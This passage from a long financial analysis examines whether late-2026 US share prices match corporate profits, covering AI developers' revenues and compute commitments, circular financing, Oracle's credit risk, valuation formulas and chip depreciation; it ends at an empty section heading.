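The remaining 10% growth also depends partly on AI. NDTV's *AI Impact On Corporate Growth Seen As Limited Outside Big Tech* reported that analysts in early 2026 expected S&P 500 profits to grow 14% that year, or 7.7% without the technology sector. They forecast 7.7% growth at utilities and 11% at industrial companies. Michael Casper, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, expected much of both sectors to gain from the hyperscalers' spending on data centres, which need electricity, cooling and backup power. Shares in the generator maker Generac and the air-conditioning company Comfort Systems had already reached records on those hopes.

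Casper added that the gains came from other companies' spending, "not some productivity/margin gain from AI". Torsten Sløk likewise saw no sign that AI was raising profit margins outside technology. After the data-centre boom ended, a factory that sold cooling equipment to data centres would lose orders, but one that used AI to cut its costs would keep the savings.

These forecasts proved too low. Analysts had expected the S&P 493's profits to grow 11% in 2026, but by May they expected 17.9%. Some of the improvement came from Micron, the oil companies and a few unusual items. In *These underdogs are a big reason S&P 500 profit growth*, Peters noted that a large tariff refund helped the carmaker Ford in the first quarter. Demand for fertilizer and lithium also lifted companies that produce raw materials.

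AI's share of the other companies' profits is hard to calculate because a utility sells electricity to both data centres and households, and a builder may work on both a data centre and a hospital. The calculations that leave out Micron or the ten biggest contributors suggest that AI explains much of the acceleration in the S&P 493's profit growth in 2026, but not that profits would have fallen without AI.

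A group's total profit can also hide trouble at its smaller members. In an example Nordqvist invented, one company's profit rises from $100 to $120 and another's halves from $10 to $5, yet their combined profit grows by almost 14%. The equal-weighted index would give both companies the same weight, so comparing it with total profits isn't entirely fair.

A simple count of companies avoids that problem. By early November, 88% of S&P 500 companies had reported third-quarter results, and 84% of those had earned more per share than analysts expected, according to MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026). That share was above the average for the past decade. This is only moderately reassuring because companies beat the estimates in most quarters, and a company can do so even when its profits fall. Earnings also beat estimates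 by an average of only 2.7%, compared with a five-year average of 7.5%. But if most companies had been entering a downturn that analysts had missed, far more of them should have fallen short of the estimates.

Companies that sell to ordinary households had the clearest problems. In May, Peters reported that Walmart customers were putting less petrol in their cars to save money, which Walmart's finance chief called "an indication of stress". The cosmetics company e.l.f. Beauty planned to cut some prices after signs that demand was falling, and Home Depot said people were reluctant to start expensive home improvements. Wealthier customers were still spending.

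### Did rising bond yields push the shares down?

If profits were growing, the most likely reason so many shares fell is the rise in bond yields. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets by holding it until it is repaid. Higher yields make borrowing more expensive and shares less attractive compared with bonds.

The timing fits fairly well with rising yields as the cause. The equal-weighted fund's run of weekly losses began in mid-August, slightly before Marketplace covered Kevin Warsh's speech about interest rates on the 28th, but long-term yields had already been climbing over the summer. Krinsky's chart for MarketWatch showed that as yields rose, a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100, which is dominated by large technology companies, pulled ahead of one tracking the Russell 2000, an index of small companies. One summer's data can't prove that yields were the cause, but the pattern makes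 sense because small companies are more sensitive to borrowing costs.

But discounting alone can't explain it, because AI shares held up better than anything else in September. Higher yields should have hurt them most, since so much of their expected profit lies far in the future. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 11%, a payment due next year loses about 1% of its present value, while one due in ten years loses almost 9%.

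Investors may have been growing more optimistic about AI quickly enough to outweigh the higher discount rate. Higher rates may instead have been hurting the other companies' *businesses*, through expensive loans and lost customers, or both may be true. If those businesses were being hurt, the bond-yield explanation is less comforting than it first appears.

One of Marketplace's examples is the homebuilder Lennar, whose shares were down 27% for the year. David Lefkowitz, head of US equities at the bank UBS, said it was "not surprising" for investors to leave companies tied to housing when mortgage rates were so high. He also mentioned oil prices, which can hurt businesses unconnected to housing. Shares in the delivery company DoorDash were down 13% for the year, and those in the meat producer Tyson Foods were down 11%. These falls cover more than nine months, so the rise in yields after August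 can't have caused all of them. Marketplace had also reported that demand for mortgages had collapsed and that consumer confidence was at its lowest in 12 years.

Analysts were becoming more optimistic about profits across the index as a whole, though. On 20 July, they expected the S&P 493's third-quarter earnings to grow by 25.5%, according to *Are “Magnificent 7” Companies Still Top Contributors to S&P 500 Earnings Growth* (Butters, 2026). By 19 October the forecast had risen to 27.7%, and the results by the end of that month were better still. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) noted in early September that analysts and companies had been more optimistic than usual about the quarter. Micron's very large profit probably accounts for some of the increase. Even so, analysts would normally have cut their forecasts if business had been getting worse at most companies, and there is little sign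 of such cuts.

Their forecasts for the fourth quarter were also rising. In July they expected the S&P 493's profits to grow 25.3%. By 20 October they expected 30.6%, compared with 23.6% for the Seven, as EconoTimes' *FactSet Sees S&P 500’s Other 493 Outpacing Magnificent Seven in Q4 Earnings* (2026) reported.

The prices of most shares outside AI were weak in September 2026, although the average fall was mild. Profits at large companies were not weak overall, even excluding the biggest winners from AI and oil. The economy was weak in some areas that depend on mortgages or on households with little money to spare. Small companies may also have been in worse shape than these figures suggest, since their shares fell sharply and the profit data cover only members of the S&P 500.

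Higher interest rates can take a while to affect profits. A homebuilder can still earn money on houses it sold before mortgage rates rose, and a company with a fixed-rate loan pays more only when it has to borrow again. Third-quarter profits are strong evidence that a general downturn hadn't begun by September, but they can't rule out a later one caused by higher rates.

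## How AI companies could fail

Most large companies outside AI were still increasing their profits in the autumn of 2026. AI developers' sales were growing much faster, but so were the industry's costs. Investors and lenders were paying a large part of those costs, and they expect customers to pay them eventually. If customers don't, some AI companies will have to shrink and others could run out of money.

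### Who pays whom

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic get money from customers, who pay to use their models, and from investors and lenders. Their largest expense is compute, the time on chips needed to train and run the models. They mostly rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which build data centres themselves or lease them from specialist operators. Much of the money ends up with chipmakers, especially Nvidia. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, including $75.2 billion from data centres.

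If customers spend less than an AI developer expected, the developer is the first to run short of money, because it has agreed years ahead to pay for computing power it may no longer need. It can use its savings or ask investors for more. If both run out, the cloud company that rents it computing power loses that income but still has to pay for the buildings and chips. A data-centre operator that has borrowed against one tenant's rent is in the worst position, because it has no other income to repay its lenders.

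Chipmakers' sales can fall before use of their chips does, because sales depend on how fast data centres are growing. Suppose an operator has 100,000 chips that last five years. Each year it replaces 20,000 and buys another 50,000 to expand. If it stops expanding, its annual orders fall from 70,000 to 20,000, or by 71%, even though all its chips are still in use.

Wang and Chen also argue that the danger varies across the industry. The big cloud companies may have strong finances while data-centre developers struggle to get electricity and can't be sure how long their equipment will stay useful.

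### What $100 billion of equipment has to earn

Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years, and its investors and lenders require a return of 10% a year. The equal yearly payment that repays them is:

yearly cash = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required return and n is the equipment's life in years. The answer is about $26.4 billion a year. In the first year, $10 billion of that is the return and the other $16.4 billion repays part of the equipment's cost. The return makes up less of each later payment as the unpaid balance shrinks, and the fifth payment clears the balance.

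This is cash left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If those costs take 40% of revenue, the equipment has to bring in about $44 billion a year, or $67 billion if it lasts only three years.

| Life of the equipment | Cash needed per year | Revenue needed at a 60% margin | Revenue needed at a 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $23.0 billion | $38.3 billion | $57.4 billion |
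| Five years | $26.4 billion | $44.0 billion | $65.9 billion |
| Three years | $40.2 billion | $67.0 billion | $100.5 billion |

Google told investors in October that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). This is an accounting estimate, and a chip may still run after six years but earn little because newer chips do the same work more cheaply.

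When prices fall, the cash left after running costs falls by a larger percentage, because those costs stay the same. In the five-year example, they are $17.6 billion a year. If prices drop 20% and the equipment does the same amount of work, annual revenue falls to $35.2 billion and the cash left over falls by a third, to $17.6 billion. Over five years, that comes to $88 billion, less than the price of the equipment. Lower prices usually attract more customers, but equipment already running at full capacity can't serve them.

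Anthropic and OpenAI have already cut their prices. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to share-offering documents described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was less than 4% of its third-quarter revenue.

Actual spending is far above $100 billion. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the 2027 total could reach $1 trillion.

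About 65% of Google's technical spending goes on servers and networks, and the rest goes on data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If the four companies' 2026 spending splits the same way, the servers last six years and the buildings last 20, that spending has to bring in about $230 billion of revenue a year at a 60% margin. If the servers last only three years, it has to bring in about $370 billion a year.

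These estimates are partly too high, because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter total, for example, went to businesses other than its cloud. But the estimates also cover only one year's spending, which makes them too low, since the equipment bought in 2025 and 2027 has to pay for itself as well.

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at $68 billion a year, bringing the total for the two leading developers to about $118 billion. Only part of that reaches the cloud companies. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). If AI developers were the only customers for the new equipment and spent the same proportion on compute, they would need about $480 billion of revenue a year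 to support $230 billion of cloud revenue. That is roughly four times what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in.

They are not the only customers, so a shortfall doesn't necessarily follow. Meta, for example, uses its own data centres to run its advertising and its AI agent, Muse. Fourfold growth is also plausible, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September.

### What the developers earn and lose

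OpenAI's third-quarter revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic had higher revenue and came much closer to covering its costs.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
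| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |

The comparison overstates Anthropic's sales relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts what its cloud partners sell for it, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. "Adjusted" results also leave out some costs. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts OpenAI's share-based pay at $2.6 billion for the quarter and notes that its adjusted loss excludes this. It also warns that an operating loss isn't the same as the cash a company uses up.

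OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of sales, down from about $1.50 in the second quarter. But its growth then seemed to stall. Its annualized revenue, a short period's sales scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that annualized revenue had barely changed in two months and was almost a fifth below OpenAI's plan for the quarter. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, had met with little enthusiasm.

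Even if OpenAI's sales stayed flat at an annual rate of $50 billion, it would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because sales had risen so much by the end of September. Two months is also a short time to judge a trend. But the stall matters because OpenAI planned its spending around faster growth.

Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. In its filing, it attributed the loss to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Such compute costs much more than compute under long contracts. Anthropic's operating loss for 2025 was more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold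 revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), so its finances had improved a great deal even with the third-quarter loss.

Anthropic also has large reserves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The much larger net losses in its accounts, including about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, came mostly from a rise in the value of notes that convert into its shares.

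By early November Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion (70%) of that and must pay it even if it doesn't use the compute.

### From spare cash to borrowed money

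The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated. Fitzgerald calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together had $209 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, in the year to September 2025 and only $62 billion in the following year. In the third quarter of 2026, all of them except Microsoft spent more cash than they brought in.

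Large technology companies have funded part of their AI buildout with outside money. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its buildout. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle have sold bonds to help fund their spending. If a data centre disappoints, a company that built it with its own cash makes less profit, but one that borrowed must also keep paying interest and repaying the debt on fixed dates.

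Companies can also have data centres built without borrowing the money themselves. A separate company raises the money, builds the data centre and owns it, and the technology company agrees to rent it. Under American accounting rules, a lease generally appears on the tenant's balance sheet only once it begins. Until then, the technology company's reported debt doesn't include the rent it has committed to pay.

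Meta has used this arrangement in Louisiana and Texas. It has promised 20% of the expected $41 billion cost, or about $8 billion, and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Google has also signed leases that haven't begun. These and some other obligations come to $152 billion, and Google has promised another $924 billion of future purchases. The total is more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, though it covers several years and includes energy and inventory as well as data centres.

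Developers are starting to take on similar obligations. Anthropic spent only $482 million on long-lived assets in the first half of 2026 because it rented nearly everything. Tully reports that the company now plans to buy chips for some data centres that other companies will operate. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic would take on much of the risk that its landlords used to carry. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a newsletter from an investment platform, mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that would stay off Anthropic's balance sheet.

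### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends money on the supplier's products. Google and Anthropic have such a relationship:

1. Google invests in Anthropic in return for shares. It reportedly owns about 14% of the company, according to the industry site The State of AI.
2. Anthropic agrees to rent compute from Google. Its November filing put the commitment at $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion in the filing a week earlier.
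3. Google buys chips and builds data centres to supply the compute, and it counts Anthropic's payments as cloud revenue.
4. Anthropic uses the compute to win more customers. Growth makes its shares more valuable, so it can raise more money and rent more compute.

Suppose Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends it all on Google's cloud, and supplying the compute costs Google $6 billion. Google reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything. In effect, it has used compute to buy $10 billion of Anthropic shares, and it has $6 billion less cash than before.

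Google's stake in Anthropic could be a good investment, and its compute sales to Anthropic are real, because Anthropic uses what it buys. But these sales make demand look stronger than outside customers' spending so far would suggest. If Anthropic collapsed, Google would lose both the value of its shares and a large customer.

The loop matters less when more of the money comes from outside it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, so its customers were covering its running costs, including rented compute, and Google's sales to Anthropic did not depend on investors' money in that period. But the $121.3 billion is mostly a commitment for future years, which Anthropic can comfortably meet only if its customers keep increasing their spending.

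OpenAI depends more on investors. Its third-quarter revenue covered only about 48% of its adjusted operating costs, so any supplier that also invests in OpenAI is more likely to be paid with its own money.

### Is there enough demand?

The best reply to all these worries is that customers want more compute than the cloud companies can supply. *谷歌暴跌、亚马逊失血、微软发债* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体, reported in October that customers were queuing for capacity and that order books stretched to 2028. Microsoft lowered its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered late. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

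Anthropic's $5 billion bill for short-term compute is also good evidence of a shortage. The company is unlikely to have paid so much more than the long-term price if cheaper compute had been available.

An AI developer can pay for data-centre capacity with investors' money, so a full data centre doesn't prove that the final customers are paying enough. Signed contracts don't prove it either, and the customer may be unable to honour them. Oracle had $638 billion of signed contracts in July, and the credit-rating agency S&P estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of that.

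Another reply is that owners can resell chips or use them for something else. Suppose $100 billion of equipment becomes obsolete for its original purpose after three years. If the owner can then sell it for $20 billion, the cash the owner needs each year falls from $40.2 billion to about $34.2 billion. To reduce that to $26.4 billion, the figure for equipment that lasts five years, the owner would have to sell it for about $46 billion, nearly half the original price.

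Old chips can hold much of their value while compute is scarce. In a slump, many owners would be selling at once to buyers who already had too many chips, so they would recover less from resale when they most needed the money. Buildings and power connections should keep their value better, because a new owner can use them for newer chips.

### Which companies could bear a loss?

Bankruptcy is a legal process for a company that can't pay its debts. A refinancing fails when a company needs new money to repay a loan or cover its losses but can't get it on acceptable terms. The company may still survive by selling assets, cancelling projects or giving new investors a large stake. For a profitable company, a fall in share price is less serious than either bankruptcy or a failed refinancing.

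The grades below are rough judgments of what would happen to each company if AI revenue fell well short of plans.

| | Bankruptcy | Failed refinancing | Lower share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Likely |
| Nvidia | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely |
| Oracle | Possible | The main danger | Likely |
| CoreWeave | Possible | The main danger | Likely |
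| OpenAI | Possible | The main danger | Likely, as a lower valuation |
| Anthropic | Unlikely for several years | Unlikely soon | Likely |

The largest buyers of AI equipment are also the richest. In July, Microsoft had the top credit rating, AAA, Alphabet was one step below it, and Amazon was one step below Alphabet. All three have large businesses that made money before the AI boom. They could also restore much of their free cash flow by cutting spending on new projects, although Alphabet's purchase commitments limit how quickly it could cut. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company could fund its plan.

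Meta is a little more exposed because it can't count on a large cloud business to rent out its spare compute. Muse is expensive to run, and Meta expects it to make money only after costs fall and sales grow. Meta hopes to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

Nvidia would lose orders quickly if its customers stopped expanding, but it has already been paid for the chips it has delivered. Its profits could drop sharply without threatening its survival.

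Oracle is in more danger. On 9 July, S&P lowered its rating to BBB−, the lowest rating for relatively safe, or "investment grade", debt. One step lower is junk, which many cautious investors can't or won't hold. S&P expected Oracle to spend about $42 billion more cash than it brought in during its 2027 fiscal year, nearly twice S&P's earlier forecast. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* that bond investors were already pricing the debt more like junk. Koharki (2026) argued in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* that even the lower rating was too generous.

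Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, goes much further and rates Oracle's debt as close to default. Dubitsky is a harsh critic, but warned of a downgrade seven months before it happened. By Dubitsky's count, Oracle has $135 billion of debt and another $300 billion of binding leases and equipment purchases. About 45% of its $664 billion of signed business depends on OpenAI. This share is roughly $300 billion, or six years of OpenAI's entire revenue at the November rate. If OpenAI paid late or paid less, Oracle would still owe its landlords and suppliers in full.

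By mid-November, insuring Oracle's debt against default cost about 3% of the insured amount each year, up from less than 0.6% a year earlier. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that price implies about a 5% chance of default each year, or a little over 20% in five years. The true chance is probably lower, because the price also includes a reward to sellers for taking the risk. These prices suggest expensive borrowing and a real risk of a junk rating, but not that bankruptcy is the most likely outcome.

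An $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico was trading at 90 cents on the dollar. If lenders want that large a discount on debt for an existing project, the next one will be harder to finance.

CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out. Unlike Oracle, which has its software business, it has no large older business to fall back on. If a major customer left, CoreWeave would have to find another quickly or persuade its lenders to wait. If it couldn't refinance its debt, it could go bankrupt sooner than Oracle would in the same position.

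OpenAI's survival depends mainly on investors. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off listing its shares until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of losses at the third-quarter rate by selling new shares worth about 3.5% of the company. If the valuation halved, it would need to sell about 7%, which existing owners would dislike but could tolerate.

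For OpenAI to run out of money, as Mallaby predicts, investors would have to refuse to fund it on almost any terms. They could refuse if its revenue stayed flat while its compute bills kept rising. Even then, its suppliers would have good reason to accept smaller or later payments, because they might recover very little if it went bankrupt. OpenAI therefore seems more likely to raise money at a much lower valuation and cut its data-centre plans than to go bankrupt.

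Anthropic has more time. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and then raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total is about half of the $441 billion that Tully found it can't avoid paying, which falls due over many years. A bad year would hurt its shareholders long before it threatened the company, but several years of weak growth would leave it with contracts it couldn't afford.

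## Whether share prices match profits

A company can pay all its bills and still be a bad investment if its shares cost too much. The right price for an AI company depends mostly on profits that are years away, so investors who agree about its current finances can disagree about what it is worth.

### The part of a price nobody can see

Wang and Chen write the price of a share as the sum of two parts:

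P = F + B

F is the fundamental value, the value today of the cash a share's owner can expect. B is the bubble component, the rest of the price. If a share costs $100 and F is $80, B is $20.

Only the share price, P, is public. The fundamental value, F, depends on cash the company hasn't earned yet and a discount rate nobody can observe. Analysts estimate the bubble, B, by subtracting their estimate of F from P, so any error in F causes an equally large error in B. The economist Eugene Fama has long raised this objection to claims about bubbles, since a share may look overpriced because the analyst's model is wrong rather than the market.

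Sensible investors can take part in a bubble. Someone who knowingly pays $20 more than a share is worth can still do well if that excess grows as fast as other investments of similar risk. At a required return of 8%, buyers must expect the excess to reach $21.60 in a year. If they also see a 10% chance each year that the bubble bursts and the excess drops to zero, it has to grow 20% in every year the bubble survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08.

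If fundamental value (F) grows 4% a year, it rises from $80 to $118 over ten years, while B rises from $20 to $124. The price rises about 7% in the first year and almost 12% in the tenth, because the faster-growing B makes up more and more of it. Some statistical tests look for this acceleration.

### How a price can fall by a fifth without a bubble

The simplest estimate of F assumes that a company's yearly cash flow grows at a steady rate g for ever. Each future payment is discounted at the rate r, and as long as r is higher than g, the payments add up to:

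price = next year's cash flow ÷ (r − g)

If investors require an 8% annual return and expect cash flow to grow 4% a year forever, a share is worth 25 times next year's cash flow. The multiple drops to 20 if they lower their growth forecast to 3% or raise their required return to 9%. Either change cuts the share's value by 20%, without any fraud or mania. Both together cut it by a third.

The effect is larger for companies with faster growth. At g = 6% the multiple is 50, and lowering g to 5% cuts it to 33.

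No company can grow 20% a year for ever, so analysts usually value AI companies in two stages, with fast growth followed by slower growth. If a company's cash flow grows 20% a year for five years after next year and 4% a year from then on, the company is worth 48 times next year's cash flow at a discount rate of 8%. About 85% of that value comes from the years after the fast growth ends. If investors then decide that the fast growth will last three years instead of five, the share price falls 22%, to 37 times next year's cash flow, even though that cash flow hasn't changed.

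OpenAI is an extreme case because it has no profits to put into the formula. Its $1.25 trillion valuation in November was about 25 times its annualized revenue. If its investors want a 10% annual return and expect the company to be worth 25 times its annual spare cash flow in five years, it would by then have to be worth about $2 trillion and generate about $80 billion of spare cash a year. OpenAI is still making large losses, but its revenue is growing fast enough to make $80 billion conceivable. A small change in the odds of reaching that figure would change the valuation by hundreds of billions of dollars.

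### What investors pay for a dollar of profit

The forward price-earnings ratio divides a share's price by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months. The S&P 500's ratio was 17.7 on 5 November 2026, its lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). Its average was 19.8 over the past five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen.

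The ratio fell because profit forecasts had risen 34% during the year and prices only 7%. Those figures imply a ratio of about 22 in January. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026) reported that it had dropped 13.5% by 21 October, two weeks after the market's peak, which puts it at about 19 on that date. Most of the year's decline in the ratio therefore came before the worst of the autumn fall in prices.

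The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December (Yardeni, *ECONOMIC WEEK AHEAD*, 2026). Analysts expected its companies to earn $427.70 per index share in 2027 (MarketWatch, *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year*, 2026), so investors were paying about 17 times the next year's expected profits.

Those forecasts may be too high. Over the past 25 years, analysts' estimates at the start of a year have been on average 5.9% above the final result. An error of that size would raise the December ratio from 17.1 to 18.1. Analysts were too optimistic in only 16 of those years, so their overestimates must have averaged more than 9%.

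In Lichtenberg's May figures, the ten largest companies, most of which are AI-linked, had 41% of the index's value and 34% of its profits. Their price-to-profit ratio was therefore about 1.2 times the index's (41/34). On Carlson's figures, the ten had about 40% of both, so their ratio would be about the same as the index's. The 2026 ranges in the table use these two splits to compare AI-linked shares with the rest.

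| | March 2000 | 21 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, forward ratio | about 25 | about 19 | 17.7 | about 17 |
| Leading shares | about 50 (technology) | 19–23 (ten largest) | 18–21 (ten largest) | 17–21 (ten largest) |
| Other shares | about 20 | 17–19 | 16–18 | 15–17 |
| S&P 500, cyclically adjusted ratio | about 43 | – | about 39 | – |

The figures for 2000 are approximate, and the one for other shares assumes that technology made up about a third of the index. The 2026 splits date from before the autumn. AI shares have fallen most since then, so the figures for the ten largest companies are probably nearer the bottom of their ranges by December.

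Relative to expected profits, shares in the leading companies are far cheaper than technology shares were in 2000, and the others are somewhat cheaper than other shares were then. Companies outside the top ten trade at 15 to 18 times expected profits, about the whole index's average over the past fifteen years. This is evidence against the idea that the entire market is expensive.

The cyclically adjusted ratio suggests the opposite. It divides the price by average inflation-adjusted profits over the past ten years, so that one unusually good or bad year doesn't distort it. The Culled Criterion's *Is the S&P 500 Cheap Now?* (2026), an article produced with AI assistance, put it near 39 in early November, more than double its long-run average and not far below its level in 2000.

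The two ratios disagree because profits have grown so quickly. At 7,297, the index was about 20 times its 2026 profits but almost 40 times its ten-year average profits, so 2026 profits must be nearly twice the average. Part of the gap exists because the cyclically adjusted ratio uses a stricter measure of profit. But steady growth of 5% a year after inflation would put a company's profits only about 23% above their ten-year average. Most American shares are reasonably priced if profits stay at their new level, but the market is very expensive if profits fall back towards the average.

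Shares also look less attractive when compared with bonds. A ratio of 17.7 means that $100 of shares comes with about $5.65 of expected profit, while ten-year government bonds paid 4.86%. The gap of about 0.8 percentage points is small, although profits, unlike a bond's payments, tend to rise with inflation. The comparison was worse for shares in March 2000, when they offered about 4% and government bonds about 6%.

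If profits stand in for cash flow in the growth formula, the autumn drop in the multiple from 19.2 to 17.7 means that r − g rose from 5.2% to 5.6%. Investors could have caused this by raising their required return, or lowering their forecast of long-run growth, by less than half a percentage point. The data can't distinguish such a change from a shrinking bubble.

### Are the profits as solid as they look?

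The strategist Ed Yardeni thinks profits justify the rise in shares. On 7 November, two days after the Nasdaq index entered a correction, he described an "earnings-led bull market" in *US MARKETS CALL* (Yardeni, 2026). Valuations were falling while profits rose sharply, and the equal-weighted S&P 500 was still near its record. He kept a year-end target of 7,900 for the standard S&P 500, which would have required a gain of about 8% in the last four weeks of the year.

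There is good evidence for this view. Late in a typical bubble, share prices rise faster than profits, but in 2026 they rose much more slowly than profits. Nvidia and the big cloud companies also have high profit margins and real customers, unlike many internet companies in 1999. Profits have been growing quickly outside the Magnificent Seven too. In October, analysts expected profits at the S&P 493 to grow faster than the Magnificent Seven's in the fourth quarter.

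But a low ratio is reassuring only if the profits last. Shares in companies whose profits rise and fall sharply often look cheapest at the top of a boom. If a chipmaker's profit jumps from $5 to $20 a share and its price is $200, the ratio is only 10. If profit then falls back to $5, the same price is 40 times profit.

#### Profits that come from other AI companies' spending

A chipmaker counts a sale as revenue when it delivers the chips, but the buyer spreads the expense over the years it expects to use them. This accounting practice is called depreciation.

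Suppose a cloud company buys $100 billion of chips that cost $40 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a $60 billion profit immediately. The cloud company spreads its $100 billion cost over the chips' assumed six-year life, so it reports an expense of only $16.7 billion in the first year. The two companies' combined reported profit for that year rises by $43.3 billion, although no AI customer has paid them anything.

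If the cloud company buys another $100 billion of chips every year, its annual expense keeps growing by $16.7 billion while the chipmaker's profit stays at $60 billion. Their combined profit disappears in the fourth year, and by the sixth they lose $40 billion a year, which is what it costs to make each year's chips. Only payments from AI customers can prevent these losses. But as long as spending keeps rising quickly, the chipmaker's new profits can hide the cloud company's growing expenses.

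Goldman Sachs estimated in September that the AI investment boom accounted for almost half of S&P 500 profit growth in 2026, according to Yam News' *高盛：AI投資撐起半數美股獲利* (2026). Ben Snider, the bank's chief US equity strategist, expected the boost to start fading in 2027 as investment slowed and depreciation rose. In the bank's adverse case, a fall in chip prices could reduce the index's profits by about 10% because chipmakers' margins had risen so sharply.

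If forecast profits for 2027 fell by 10%, to about $385 a share, the price-to-earnings ratio at the December index level would rise from 17 to 19, roughly its ten-year average. That weakens the gloomier claims, but investors rarely keep paying an average multiple for profits that have just started to fall.

#### Gains on stakes in AI developers

Gains on Anthropic shares made up 48% of Alphabet's pre-tax profit and 39% of Amazon's in the first quarter of 2026, according to Dhillon. An investor who paid 20 times Alphabet's annualized profit for that quarter was paying about 38 times what its businesses earned, ignoring tax.

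This kind of profit is circular. When investors become more optimistic about AI, Anthropic's value rises, which raises Alphabet's reported profit and makes Alphabet's own shares look cheaper relative to that profit. If optimism fades, the gains turn into losses just as the shares fall. This distorts the forward ratio less than a ratio based on past profits, because analysts can't easily forecast such gains.

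The gains also make the coming slowdown look sharper than it is. In November, Goldman Sachs expected S&P 500 profit growth to drop from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *Goldman Sachs Flags Sharp Slowdown In US Corporate Profits* (2026). A December forecast that left out the effect of equity stakes put growth at about 30% in 2026 and 18% in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026). In both forecasts, profits in 2027 are about 50% above their 2025 level. The bank expected growth of 11% in 2028, which would bring profits to $460 a share, while other analysts expected $499.

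#### How long the chips last

Companies choose the period over which they depreciate their equipment, within limits set by accountants. Google uses six years for its servers. If the servers turn out to be useful for only three, today's reported profits are too high.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $475 billion on servers and networks in 2026, assuming the other three divide their spending as Google does. Depreciating that over three years instead of six would raise the yearly expense from about $79 billion to $158 billion. The extra $79 billion equals between 2% and 3% of the S&P 500's yearly profits. That wouldn't make a reasonably priced index expensive, but it comes from just one year's purchases by four companies, and it would hurt those four much more than the average company.

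A longer depreciation period moves expenses into later years without bringing in any more money. It raises reported profits most when spending is growing fast, as it is now.

#### Nvidia's late accounts

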